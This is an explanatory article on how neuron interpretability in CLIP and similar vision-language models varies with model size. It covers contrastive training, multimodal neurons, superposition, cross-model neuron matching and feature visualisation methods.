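# How Interpretable Neurons and Features Change with Model Size in CLIP and Similar Vision-Language Models

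## CLIP models, the ways they grow, and what counts as a neuron

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in January 2021. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Training moves the two vectors closer when the picture and caption match. The model learns about dogs, logos or cities from 400 million internet pictures and the words that accompanied them, without a fixed list of categories.

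Two months after the release, OpenAI reported that one of CLIP's image encoders contained multimodal neurons, single units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to a spider, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero. CLIP models come in many sizes, and such neurons may become easier or harder to understand as the models grow. Comparing sizes requires specifying what has grown and what is being counted.

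### The contrastive objective

Training proceeds in batches of image-caption pairs. Call the image encoder's vector for a picture $u$ and the text encoder's vector for a caption $v$. The model compares the two by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results; $|u|$ and $|v|$ are the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A batch of $N$ pairs yields $N^2$ similarities, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ captions as options, and each caption as a question with the $N$ images as options. Writing $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$:

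$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{sS_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{sS_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{sS_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{sS_{ji}}}\right]$$

The model learns the scale factor $s$ along with its weights, and a larger $s$ magnifies small differences in similarity. In the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021) capped $s$ at 100 and used batches of 32,768 pairs.

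Three pairs are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the similarities partway through training are these, with $s = 10$:

| | "a dog in snow" | "a grand piano" | "a bridge at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Piano drawing | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bridge photo | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Along the rows, the model gives the dog photo's true caption a probability of 0.67 and the piano photo's 0.82. It mismatches the bridge photo, giving the dog caption 0.57 and the true caption 0.35. Down the columns, the true images get probabilities of 0.55, 0.88 and 0.42. The loss is 0.54, compared with 1.10 for assigning equal probability to all three options. The next training step adjusts both encoders to raise the numbers on the diagonal and lower the rest, and the bridge photo contributes most to the change.

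The loss depends only on the final vectors, so it does not directly train any neuron inside the encoder to represent a single concept. Neurons that represent one concept are a by-product of training. Google's later SigLIP models replace the multiple-choice questions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and text, which makes nine decisions in the table above. They still learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, so they also count as contrastive vision-language models.

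### Two image encoders and two kinds of neuron

OpenAI built CLIP with two designs of image encoder. The older design is the ResNet, a convolutional network. Each of its layers slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. This map is called a channel, and each channel in a CLIP ResNet counts as one neuron. The last block of the RN50x4 model has 2,560 channels, each covering a 9 by 9 grid of positions.

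To get from these maps to a single vector, CLIP uses attention pooling, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write out as a sum. The model first averages the activations over all positions and adds that average to the list as an extra entry. Several attention heads, working in parallel, then each assign weights to the entries, with the weights of one head summing to 1:

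$$u=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^h\,z_i\,W^h$$

Here $u$ is the image vector, $z_i$ holds the activations of all neurons at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to that position, and $W^h$ is a learned matrix that maps the result into the space shared with text. Each neuron can therefore affect the output through every head.

The other design is the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into square patches (256 for a 224-pixel image and 14-pixel patches) and represents each patch by a vector. In every layer, attention moves information between patches, and a feed-forward network processes each patch by itself, expanding its vector to a larger number of hidden units and compressing it again. A neuron in a ViT is one of those hidden units. The standard design has four times as many hidden units in each layer as the vector has entries, so ViT-L, whose vectors have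 1,024 entries, has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in all.

Under both definitions, the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This sets individual units apart from arbitrary mixtures of units, but it does not make the two kinds of unit comparable one for one.

### The sizes

| Model | Image encoder (millions of parameters) | Both encoders (millions) | Input side (pixels) | Depth (blocks or layers) | Width of last layer | Neurons in last layer | Text-encoder width |
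|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 38 | 102 | 224 | 16 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |
| RN101 | 56 | 120 | 224 | 33 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |
| RN50x4 | 87 | 178 | 288 | 26 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 640 |
| RN50x16 | 167 | 291 | 384 | 40 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 768 |
| RN50x64 | about 420 | 623 | 448 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88 | 151 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 150 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 512 |
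| ViT-L/14 | 304 | 428 | 224 | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 | 304 | 428 | 336 | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 768 |

The resolutions, depths and widths come from Radford and colleagues, who gave no parameter counts for these models. The counts come from later works that reused the models. *CLIP-RD* (2026) supplies those for the two smallest ResNet encoders, and *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) supplies those for the vision transformers. Those for the middle ResNets come from *pretrained models*, a guide to OpenCLIP, an open-source library for training and loading such models. The guide lists 623 million parameters for RN50x64 beside image-encoder counts for the other models, but this figure appears to include both the image and text encoders. A text encoder of its width has about 203 million parameters, which leaves about 420 million for the image encoder. Plotting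 interpretability against the uncorrected figure would therefore overstate the size of the largest ResNet by about half.

Open successors go well beyond this range. OpenCLIP's ViT-H, ViT-g and ViT-bigG have image encoders with 632 million, 1.01 billion and 1.84 billion parameters. Google's SigLIP 2 ranges from a ViT-B to a model labelled "gopt". OpenCLIP's results page lists "gopt" at 384 pixels and Meta's PE-Core bigG/14 at 448. Meta's MetaCLIP 2 includes an H/14 at 378 pixels, which *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares with other encoders.

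### What "scale" runs together

Radford and colleagues made the three larger ResNets by spending roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the compute of a ResNet-50, dividing the extra compute among width, depth and input resolution. They widened the text encoder in proportion but kept its depth fixed, because they had found performance less sensitive to the text encoder's capacity. From RN50x4 to RN50x64, the last layer grows from 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, the number of blocks from 26 to 64, the input image from 288 to 448 pixels per side, and the text encoder's width from 640 to 1,024. Because all four change together, comparing these two models alone cannot show which change caused any difference in their neurons.

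Some pairs in the table come closer to a controlled comparison. RN50 and RN101 have the same last-layer width, resolution and text-encoder width, and differ mainly in depth. The two versions of ViT-L/14 differ in resolution, and the 336-pixel version was trained for one additional epoch at that resolution. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same number of neurons, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into four times as many patches. According to *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026), compute rises from 14.8 to 41.1 billion operations while the parameter count barely changes.

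OpenAI trained all nine models on the same 400 million image-text pairs, but later models used other data. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2023) used the public collections LAION-400M (407 million pairs) and LAION-2B (2.3 billion). Data can matter as much as size. A common measure is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The model compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, with no training on the labels. On OpenCLIP's results page, ViT-L/14 reaches 75.5% with OpenAI's data, 75.3% with LAION-2B, 79.2% with DataComp-1B and 81.4% with DFN-2B. ViT-bigG, which has six times as many parameters in its image encoder, reaches 80.1% with LAION-2B. A comparison of OpenAI's ViT-L with OpenCLIP's bigG therefore mixes the effect of size with a difference in data that is large enough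 to hide or mimic that effect.

The size of the text encoder is the easiest of these quantities to overlook, since the neurons of interest are in the image encoder. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied it separately. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on two collections of about 3 and 12 million pairs. They kept patch size, resolution, vocabulary and the size of the shared vector fixed.

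For most image encoders, performance rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. On the larger collection, ViT-B/16 averaged 37.7% over 30 zero-shot tasks with its standard text encoder of 63 million parameters, and 38.1% with one of 18 million. Char and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, because oversized text encoders kept lowering the loss on the training pairs while the loss on unseen pairs rose. To test this, they doubled the weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero) on the text encoder only. This raised the performance of a Base image encoder with the largest text encoder by 2.3 percentage points, whereas doubling it on the image encoder instead lowered performance by 0.7 points. Their collections are far smaller than OpenAI's 400 million pairs, and they warn that the effect could shrink or disappear with more data.

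A side result may matter more for the study of neurons. With the design of the image encoder held fixed, a larger text encoder spread the image vectors more evenly through the shared space. What an image encoder learns therefore depends partly on the text encoder it is trained with, even when the number of neurons stays the same. The grid also contains one clean comparison of widths, between the Atto and Base image encoders, which both have 12 layers but have 1,024 and 3,072 neurons per layer, respectively. The paper measures performance and does not examine neurons, but others could, because Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero have released the models from the larger collection as *CLIP Asymmetric Encoder-Scaling Models (CC12M)*.

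### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. A single neuron may represent it, or it may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. For example, OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they searched RN50x4 for a San Francisco neuron and found none. The concept also didn't break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They guessed that the model stores it as a direction or in some more complicated form.

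Conversely, a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Deciding what is unrelated takes judgement. Bu and Gandelsman describe a neuron in RN50x16 whose closest words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", which could be called three concepts or one shape. They also ran a test that doesn't depend on this judgement, replacing each neuron's effect on the output with its single best direction. ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%, and with four directions per neuron it was 70.0%, still below the original. This suggests that many neurons contribute more than one thing.

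The leading hypothesis about why is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When two are present, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together, and most things a photograph might contain are absent from most photographs. However, at least one of the two neurons must respond to more than one feature.

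If polysemantic neurons result from a shortage of room, a wider model can give more concepts a neuron of their own, and its neurons should be easier to interpret. But a larger model may also learn more concepts, including rarer and finer ones, and pack them in as tightly as before or tighter. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. OpenAI's own ResNets add less room for concepts than their names suggest, since the image encoder grows elevenfold from RN50 to RN50x64 but its last layer only doubles. Features are much harder to count than neurons, and researchers have mostly approached the problem indirectly, by inspecting what neurons respond to or by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into a longer list of directions.

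## Multimodal neurons in CLIP ResNets of different sizes

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP image encoders. They found multimodal neurons in every size they examined, then focused on RN50x4, a middle-sized model. Their comparison between sizes consists of a few remarks about which neurons recurred and one range of percentages. The text names only RN50x4 among the four models, so readers can't order those remarks by model size.

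The word "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers recording from electrodes in people's brains reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Older vision networks also had neurons that detect people. A typical one in Inception v1, a network trained on labelled photographs, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

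Goh and colleagues also saw much the same features in an early variant of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Learning from captions may therefore be enough to produce such neurons, even without contrastive training.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Each of these layers has thousands of neurons, so the team began with quick checks. They looked at a neuron's natural exemplars (the dataset images that activate it most) and feature visualisations (images optimised to activate it). They also rendered English words as images, fed them to the image encoder and listed the words that activated each neuron most.

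The activations for pictures of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, largely because both pictures show black letters on white. Subtracting the average activations over 10,000 English words removes most of this effect. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" is then 0.52, the highest the team saw with any word that doesn't contain "terror".

With these checks, Goh and colleagues sorted selected neurons into families by hand. A person neuron responds to one public figure. A region neuron responds to a place's city names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often to its position on an unlabelled map. Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. The happiness neuron, for example, responds to smiles and to the word "joy". Other families cover religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes, art styles, colours, periods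 of time and the number of times an object appears. A few neurons respond to spelling, such as words ending in "-ing". Because the team picked the neurons to illustrate the families, the number shown in each family can't be used to estimate how common that family is at a given model size.

For a few neurons, they also plotted what the neuron responds to at every level of activation. They divided the range from the neuron's lowest to highest activation into equal intervals and drew the same number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the model to fill the outermost intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The plot shows each category's share of the images in each interval.

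The team labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. Associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. Images of black and gay rights pushed it below zero, but the sample held only four, so the team collected the top ten search results for each topic. These reliably gave values of roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

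Such a plot shows a neuron's precision (the share of its strong activations that belong to the concept) but not its recall (the share of the concept's images that activate it strongly). Suppose a million images include 100 of Trump, and 50 of these and 5 others activate the neuron above 30 standard deviations. The top of the plot is then 91% Trump. The other 50 Trump images could have activations near zero, among hundreds of thousands of unrelated images, and a sample of a few dozen from that range would almost certainly miss them. Checking recall requires starting with images of the concept. The team did this by searching for photographs of eleven well-known people giving speeches and measuring the neuron's response to each person.

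A neuron's medium activations can also have different causes from its strongest ones. One neuron in RN50x4 responds most to the word "Ghana", and its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols of African countries. Medium activations are far more common, and labelling over 400 images showed that at this level the neuron responds mostly to the ethnicity of the people pictured, which natural exemplars alone would not have revealed.

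Comparing plots for the same concept at two sizes would show whether the larger model's neuron is more selective. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 1,500 images for their plots but didn't make this comparison. It is one of the more direct tests available and would require several hundred labels per neuron.

### What a sample of fifty can show

To estimate how many neurons make sense to people, the team classified 50 neurons from the last layer. They judged 38 interpretable (76%) and 9 polysemantic with interpretable facets (18%), and could not make sense of the remaining 3 (6%). A facet is one of several distinct kinds of image to which the same neuron responds. Their 95% confidence interval for the first figure, 64% to 88%, follows from the usual approximation:

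$$0.76\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{50}}=0.76\pm0.12$$

The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 63% to 86%. Both intervals account only for sampling error. They don't account for disagreement about what counts as interpretable, and the article reports no second judge. It also doesn't report how the 50 neurons were divided among the four models.

A comparison of sizes would need many more neurons. Suppose 76% of neurons are interpretable in one model and 86% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% level, the number of neurons needed from each model is approximately

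$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.1824+0.1204)}{0.10^2}\approx 237$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 240. With 50 neurons per model, the chance of detecting this difference is about one in four, and the test would be dependable only if the larger model's share rose to about 95% or fell to about 50%. Distinguishing 76% from 81% would require about 1,050 neurons per model, half of RN50's last layer.

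The 76% figure is therefore good evidence that most neurons in this layer are interpretable by the team's standard, and OpenAI drew the same conclusion for RN50x4. The figure is not evidence of whether the share rises or falls with model size.

### Neurons that recur and neurons that don't

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some seemed to lack a UK neuron. RN50x4 had three neurons for different parts of Africa. Some other models also had several, and some had a single neuron for the whole continent. According to the team, it is partly random which people and regions get a neuron.

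They suggest that CLIP is more likely to have a neuron for a person who appears often in the training data and provokes strong reactions. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and they guess that data collected in 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. The explanation is plausible, but the two factors are hard to separate in Trump's case because he both appeared very often and provoked very strong reactions. Training the same ResNet on captions from different years would test the effect of frequency. Testing the effect of reactions would require comparing people whom the captions mention equally often but with different degrees of feeling.

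How often captions mention a region can't fully explain how reliably models have a neuron for it. English captions probably mention the UK at least as often as Australia, yet models have an Australia neuron more reliably. Goh and colleagues propose that models are less reliable in having a neuron for a concept when it fits into a natural larger category. A model without a UK neuron seems to include the UK in a Europe neuron, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent and has no obvious larger category.

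This account also fits the African neurons, but the team devised it after seeing the pattern, and chance could have produced something similar. Suppose 20 regions each have a 50% chance of getting their own neuron in any given model, regardless of their place in a hierarchy. Each region then has a 1/16 chance of having a neuron in all four models, so on average 1.25 of the 20 will, and there is a 72% chance that at least one will. Some regions could therefore have a neuron in every model while others sometimes lack one, even though all have the same underlying probability. Finding a neuron in four models out of four is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run rate as low as 47%.

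The folding account makes testable predictions. New Zealand and Portugal should have less dependable neurons than Australia, and a Europe neuron should respond more strongly to "London" in models that lack a UK neuron than in models that have one. Parent neurons in RN50x4 give mixed evidence on the second prediction. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to places covered by a narrower neuron, such as the West Coast one, but the Europe neuron does respond to the names of European cities.

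If a shortage of room causes the folding, wider models should have more of the narrow neurons. The article doesn't say which models lacked the UK neuron or had only one for Africa, so its examples can't be used to test this. Even if it listed the models by size, the effect of size couldn't be separated from chance differences between training runs, because each size was trained only once. Two RN50 models trained from different random initializations might differ over the UK neuron as much as RN50 and RN50x64 do.

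The team's one numerical comparison concerns region neurons. They counted a neuron as strictly geographic if its five most activating words were all names of continents, countries, provinces or cities, or related adjectives, names for inhabitants and currencies. In RN50x4, 64 of 2,560 neurons met this standard, or 2.5%. In the other models the share was between 2% and 4%. The widths of OpenAI's ResNets turn that range into counts:

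| Model | Neurons in last layer | Count at 2% | Count at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 or RN101 | 2,048 | 41 | 82 |
| RN50x4 | 2,560 | 64 (measured, 2.5%) | |
| RN50x16 | 3,072 | 61 | 123 |
| RN50x64 | 4,096 | 82 | 164 |

The range is too wide to show how the number of strictly geographic neurons changes with model size. If the share were 4% in RN50 and 2% in RN50x64, both models would have 82 such neurons, and all the added width would have gone to other kinds of neurons. If the shares were reversed, the count would have quadrupled from 41 to 164. Publishing each model's share would show which case is closer to the truth, and calculating it requires only the weights and a word list.

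The count also depends on how strict the definition is. Many region neurons respond to words that point to a place indirectly, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. Goh and colleagues estimated how many such neurons the strict rule missed and put the regional share at about 4% on a conservative definition and up to 8% on a liberal one, or roughly 100 to 200 neurons in RN50x4. They estimate that about 4% of these regional neurons concern Africa, which has about 15% of the world's population. A word-based count could also rise with model size without any change in how the neurons respond to photographs, because larger models take larger images and may recognise rendered words better.

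### Neurons with two meanings

Many CLIP neurons are polysemantic, and the concepts that share a neuron often have a superficial link. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". The concepts overlap in one facet, such as the spelling of their names, but the neuron also responds to photographs and drawings of each. By contrast, the team had earlier concluded that an Inception v1 neuron that responds to cars and cats' heads detects two independent things.

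They offer several explanations for conjoined neurons. The link may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the two words apart, or the words may still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as when the lettering is very large. Sharing a neuron may also be an efficient way to pack concepts, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. Some links may be coincidences, since so many facets could overlap.

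Changing resolution and width separately would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model confuses similar words because it can't resolve their letters, a higher input resolution should reduce the number of conjoined neurons even at the same width. If packing is the cause, a wider layer should reduce that number at the same resolution, unless the model uses the extra neurons for new concepts. OpenAI's larger ResNets increase resolution and width together, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

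A student project supervised by one of Goh's co-authors traced how multimodal neurons form in RN50. The model's last layer contained many of the same kinds of neuron as RN50x4, including ones for letters, hats, Buddha and Trump. The last block of a ResNet adds its output to the activations from the previous block, so each neuron receives two contributions. The students expected to find neurons that responded to pictures because of one contribution and to words because of the other.

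The students found a few such cases. One neuron responds to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. The earlier block supplied the response to "you", and the last block's own computation supplied the response to wounds. On a feature visualisation of this neuron, 99.66% of the input came from the earlier block, and nearly all the images that activated it most strongly were of "you". By the same measure, about 86% of the layer's neurons received more than 90% of their input from the earlier block. Most neurons in RN50's last layer therefore seem to carry forward a meaning that the network had already formed.

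The students had doubts about the method because an artificial image that strongly activates a neuron may show only one of its meanings. They proposed repeating the measurement on each neuron's top 100 natural exemplars. If the result holds, it complicates comparisons of the models' last layers, because RN50 has 16 blocks and RN50x64 has 64, so their last layers may be at different distances from where the concepts form. Comparing several late layers of each model would guard against this.

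The students took their visualisations from Microscope, OpenAI's online catalogue of neurons. When OpenAI announced the multimodal neurons, it added visualisations and natural exemplars for every neuron in RN50x4, and the students' work shows that the catalogue also covered RN50. Goh's diagram of neuron families linked neurons from all four surveyed models to Microscope. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and RN101 with the announcement, and RN50's were already public, so researchers can compute activations for these three models even if the catalogue goes offline.

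### Matching neurons by their activations

Comparing labels such as "Australia neuron" depends on the person who assigns them. A more objective approach is to show two models the same images and see whether a neuron in one rises and falls with a neuron in the other. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, worked out a procedure for this. They stretch the two neurons' activation maps to the same grid and compute the Pearson correlation over all images and positions:

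$$r=\frac{\sum_{i,x}(a_{ix}-\bar a)(b_{ix}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(a_{ix}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{i,x}(b_{ix}-\bar b)^2}}$$

The activations of the two neurons at position $x$ of image $i$ are $a_{ix}$ and $b_{ix}$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means that the neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, whatever the scale of their activations. An invented example with one value per image shows the idea:

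| Image | Neuron A (small model) | Neuron B (large model) | Neuron C (large model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Sydney Opera House | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| The word "Australia" | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| Tower Bridge | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A has a correlation of 0.98 with B and −0.70 with C. But every neuron has a best match, even if the match is poor, so the procedure keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's closest matches. This removes many accidental pairs.

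This rule would also give a way to test whether a model folds the UK into Europe. Suppose one model has only a Europe neuron and another has both a Europe neuron and a UK neuron. The UK neuron would probably match the first model's Europe neuron best, but that neuron would match the second model's Europe neuron best. If only the single best match counts, the UK neuron would have no mutual partner. We would expect this one-way match if the first model folds the UK into Europe, so a study of CLIP sizes should record one-way matches as well.

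*Rosetta Neurons* compared eight networks, including image generators, classifiers and a CLIP ResNet-50. It typically used 1,600 generated images and the five closest matches, and found around 50 shared concepts for a given set of models, including outlines, colours and parts of animals. It tested only one size of CLIP.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the method to models of increasing size. The models were OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and ViT-bigG/14, and the 4.4-billion-parameter EVA-02-E/14. The team matched each one to a diffusion model (a type of image generator) of similar size. Using 50,000 generated images, they compared neurons from all layers and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match.

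Across the vision models studied, the number of matches grew more slowly than the number of neurons, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons therefore multiplies the matches by about 1.4 to 1.6. From 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the number of matches would rise four- to sevenfold, while the share of neurons with a match would fall to about 25–45% of its starting value.

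Two checks make it unlikely that the matching procedure creates this trend. Untrained networks gave few matches and no steady increase, and pairing activations from different image positions at random left only about 20 to 100 matches. However, one family of trained models, DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, had no steady trend in its match counts. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints its training places on intermediate layers are the reason, so the growth may depend on the training method.

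They explain the power law with a model of limited room. Rank the features of the data by how useful they are, and let the usefulness of the feature at rank $r$ be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the best single neuron isolates that feature from everything else. A network with $N$ neurons has a total amount of isolation proportional to $N$, which it distributes so as to maximise

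$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since cleaning up a muddled feature helps more than polishing one that is already clear. The best distribution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, as does the number of features clean enough to match across models.

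With $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, the cutoff is $1+\sqrt N$, so a network of 10,000 neurons isolates features to some degree up to rank 101, and one of 40,000 up to rank 201. If a match requires a score of at least 3, the number of matchable features rises from about 50 to about 100. The tenth feature's score rises from 101 to 403. The larger network isolates more features and isolates each of the most useful ones more cleanly, but the fraction of its neurons that match a feature is half as large.

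In this model, added width therefore relieves crowding only for the most useful features. But the model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size, so its fit to the counts is not evidence that they do.

Dravid and colleagues tested the prediction about cleanliness on about 1,000 OpenCLIP neurons per model size, half of them matched and half unmatched. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the top 20 images for each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of neurons judged to respond to one feature rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Unmatched neurons also make up a larger share of the total in larger models, so the average neuron could become harder to interpret even while matched neurons become easier to interpret.

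GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect. When predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This check covered only ViT-B/16, so GPT-5.4's accuracy could differ for larger models, whose neurons may respond to finer or less familiar features.

These results also provide little evidence about multimodal neurons in particular. The generated images followed the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which are mostly animals and objects. Such images would rarely activate a Trump neuron or show whether an Australia neuron responds to the written name. The diffusion models paired with CLIP also came from three different families, so their design changed along with CLIP's size.

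Neither study directly matched neurons in one CLIP size with neurons in another. Doing so for OpenAI's ResNets would require a shared set of photographs, drawings and rendered words covering many people and places. RN50 and RN101 are a good first pair because they differ mainly in depth. Matching RN50 with a second RN50 trained from a different random initialization would show how much disagreement comes from randomness in training alone. One could begin to attribute the difference between RN50 and RN50x64 to size only if they shared clearly fewer neurons than the two RN50s did.

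## How feature visualisation draws what a neuron responds to

Some of the feature visualisations that Goh and colleagues made for CLIP's neurons were surprising. An early one, for a neuron that responds to southern Africa, contained the text "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the title of a South African television drama. The image for a Jesus Christ neuron showed a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary.

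Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, whereas a photograph that activates the neuron also contains things that just happen to be in the scene. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats feature visualisation as evidence of a causal link between what the image shows and the neuron's response. An optimised image is only useful if people can recognise what it shows, and most of the method's details are there to make that possible.

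### Following the gradient

The method works because a program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change a neuron's activation. Write $x$ for the image and $a(x)$ for the activation. The program then does the following:

1. It fills the image with random noise. For RN50x4 this means 248,832 numbers (288 by 288 pixels, with three colour values each).
2. It runs the image through the network and reads off $a(x)$. For a ResNet neuron, it usually averages over all positions of the neuron's map.
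3. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient $\nabla a(x)$, which gives, for each colour value, how fast the activation rises as that value rises.
4. It moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new image.

Each round replaces $x$ with $x+\eta\,\nabla a(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set out the standard recipe, used 2,560 steps per image with Adam, a variant of this rule that adapts the step size for each number separately.

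### Why the plain method produces noise

Without further constraints, feature visualisation produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why these patterns appear, but they attribute much of the effect to layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network.

If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel falls in two windows and the rest fall in only one. If all the filter's weights are equal, the gradient along a row runs 2, 1, 2, 1, and each optimisation step adds a little of that striped pattern to the image. In two dimensions, the stripes become a checkerboard.

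A strip of four pixels, with values between −1 and 1, is enough to show both the problem and two of the remedies. Let the neuron's activation be $3x_1-x_2+3x_3-x_4$. Starting from grey (all zeros), gradient ascent heads straight for alternating light and dark pixels:

| Strip | Activation | Roughness | Activation minus half the roughness | Average activation with a copy shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
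| Even (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Striped (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Roughness here is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The stripes win on activation alone but lose once the program subtracts a penalty for roughness. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general form as

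$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\;\left[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\right]$$

The regulariser $R$ penalises unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising roughness also discourages genuine detail. In the example, a single sharp edge such as (1, 1, −1, −1) has a roughness of 4 and loses 2 points, even though photographs contain many edges. Blurring the image at each step has much the same drawback.

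**Random shifts and rotations** are another way to remove noise. Before each step, the program slightly moves, resizes and rotates the image, so the search favours images that activate the neuron on average over many such changes. This works because moving the stripes by one pixel turns an activation of 8 into −8, while the even strip keeps its 4 (last column of the table). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted each image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

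These settings may not suit every size of CLIP. A 16-pixel shift is about 7% of the width of RN50's input image but less than 4% of RN50x64's. Fel and colleagues also say that deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations. A poor image from a large model may therefore result from badly chosen settings or from a neuron that is hard to interpret.

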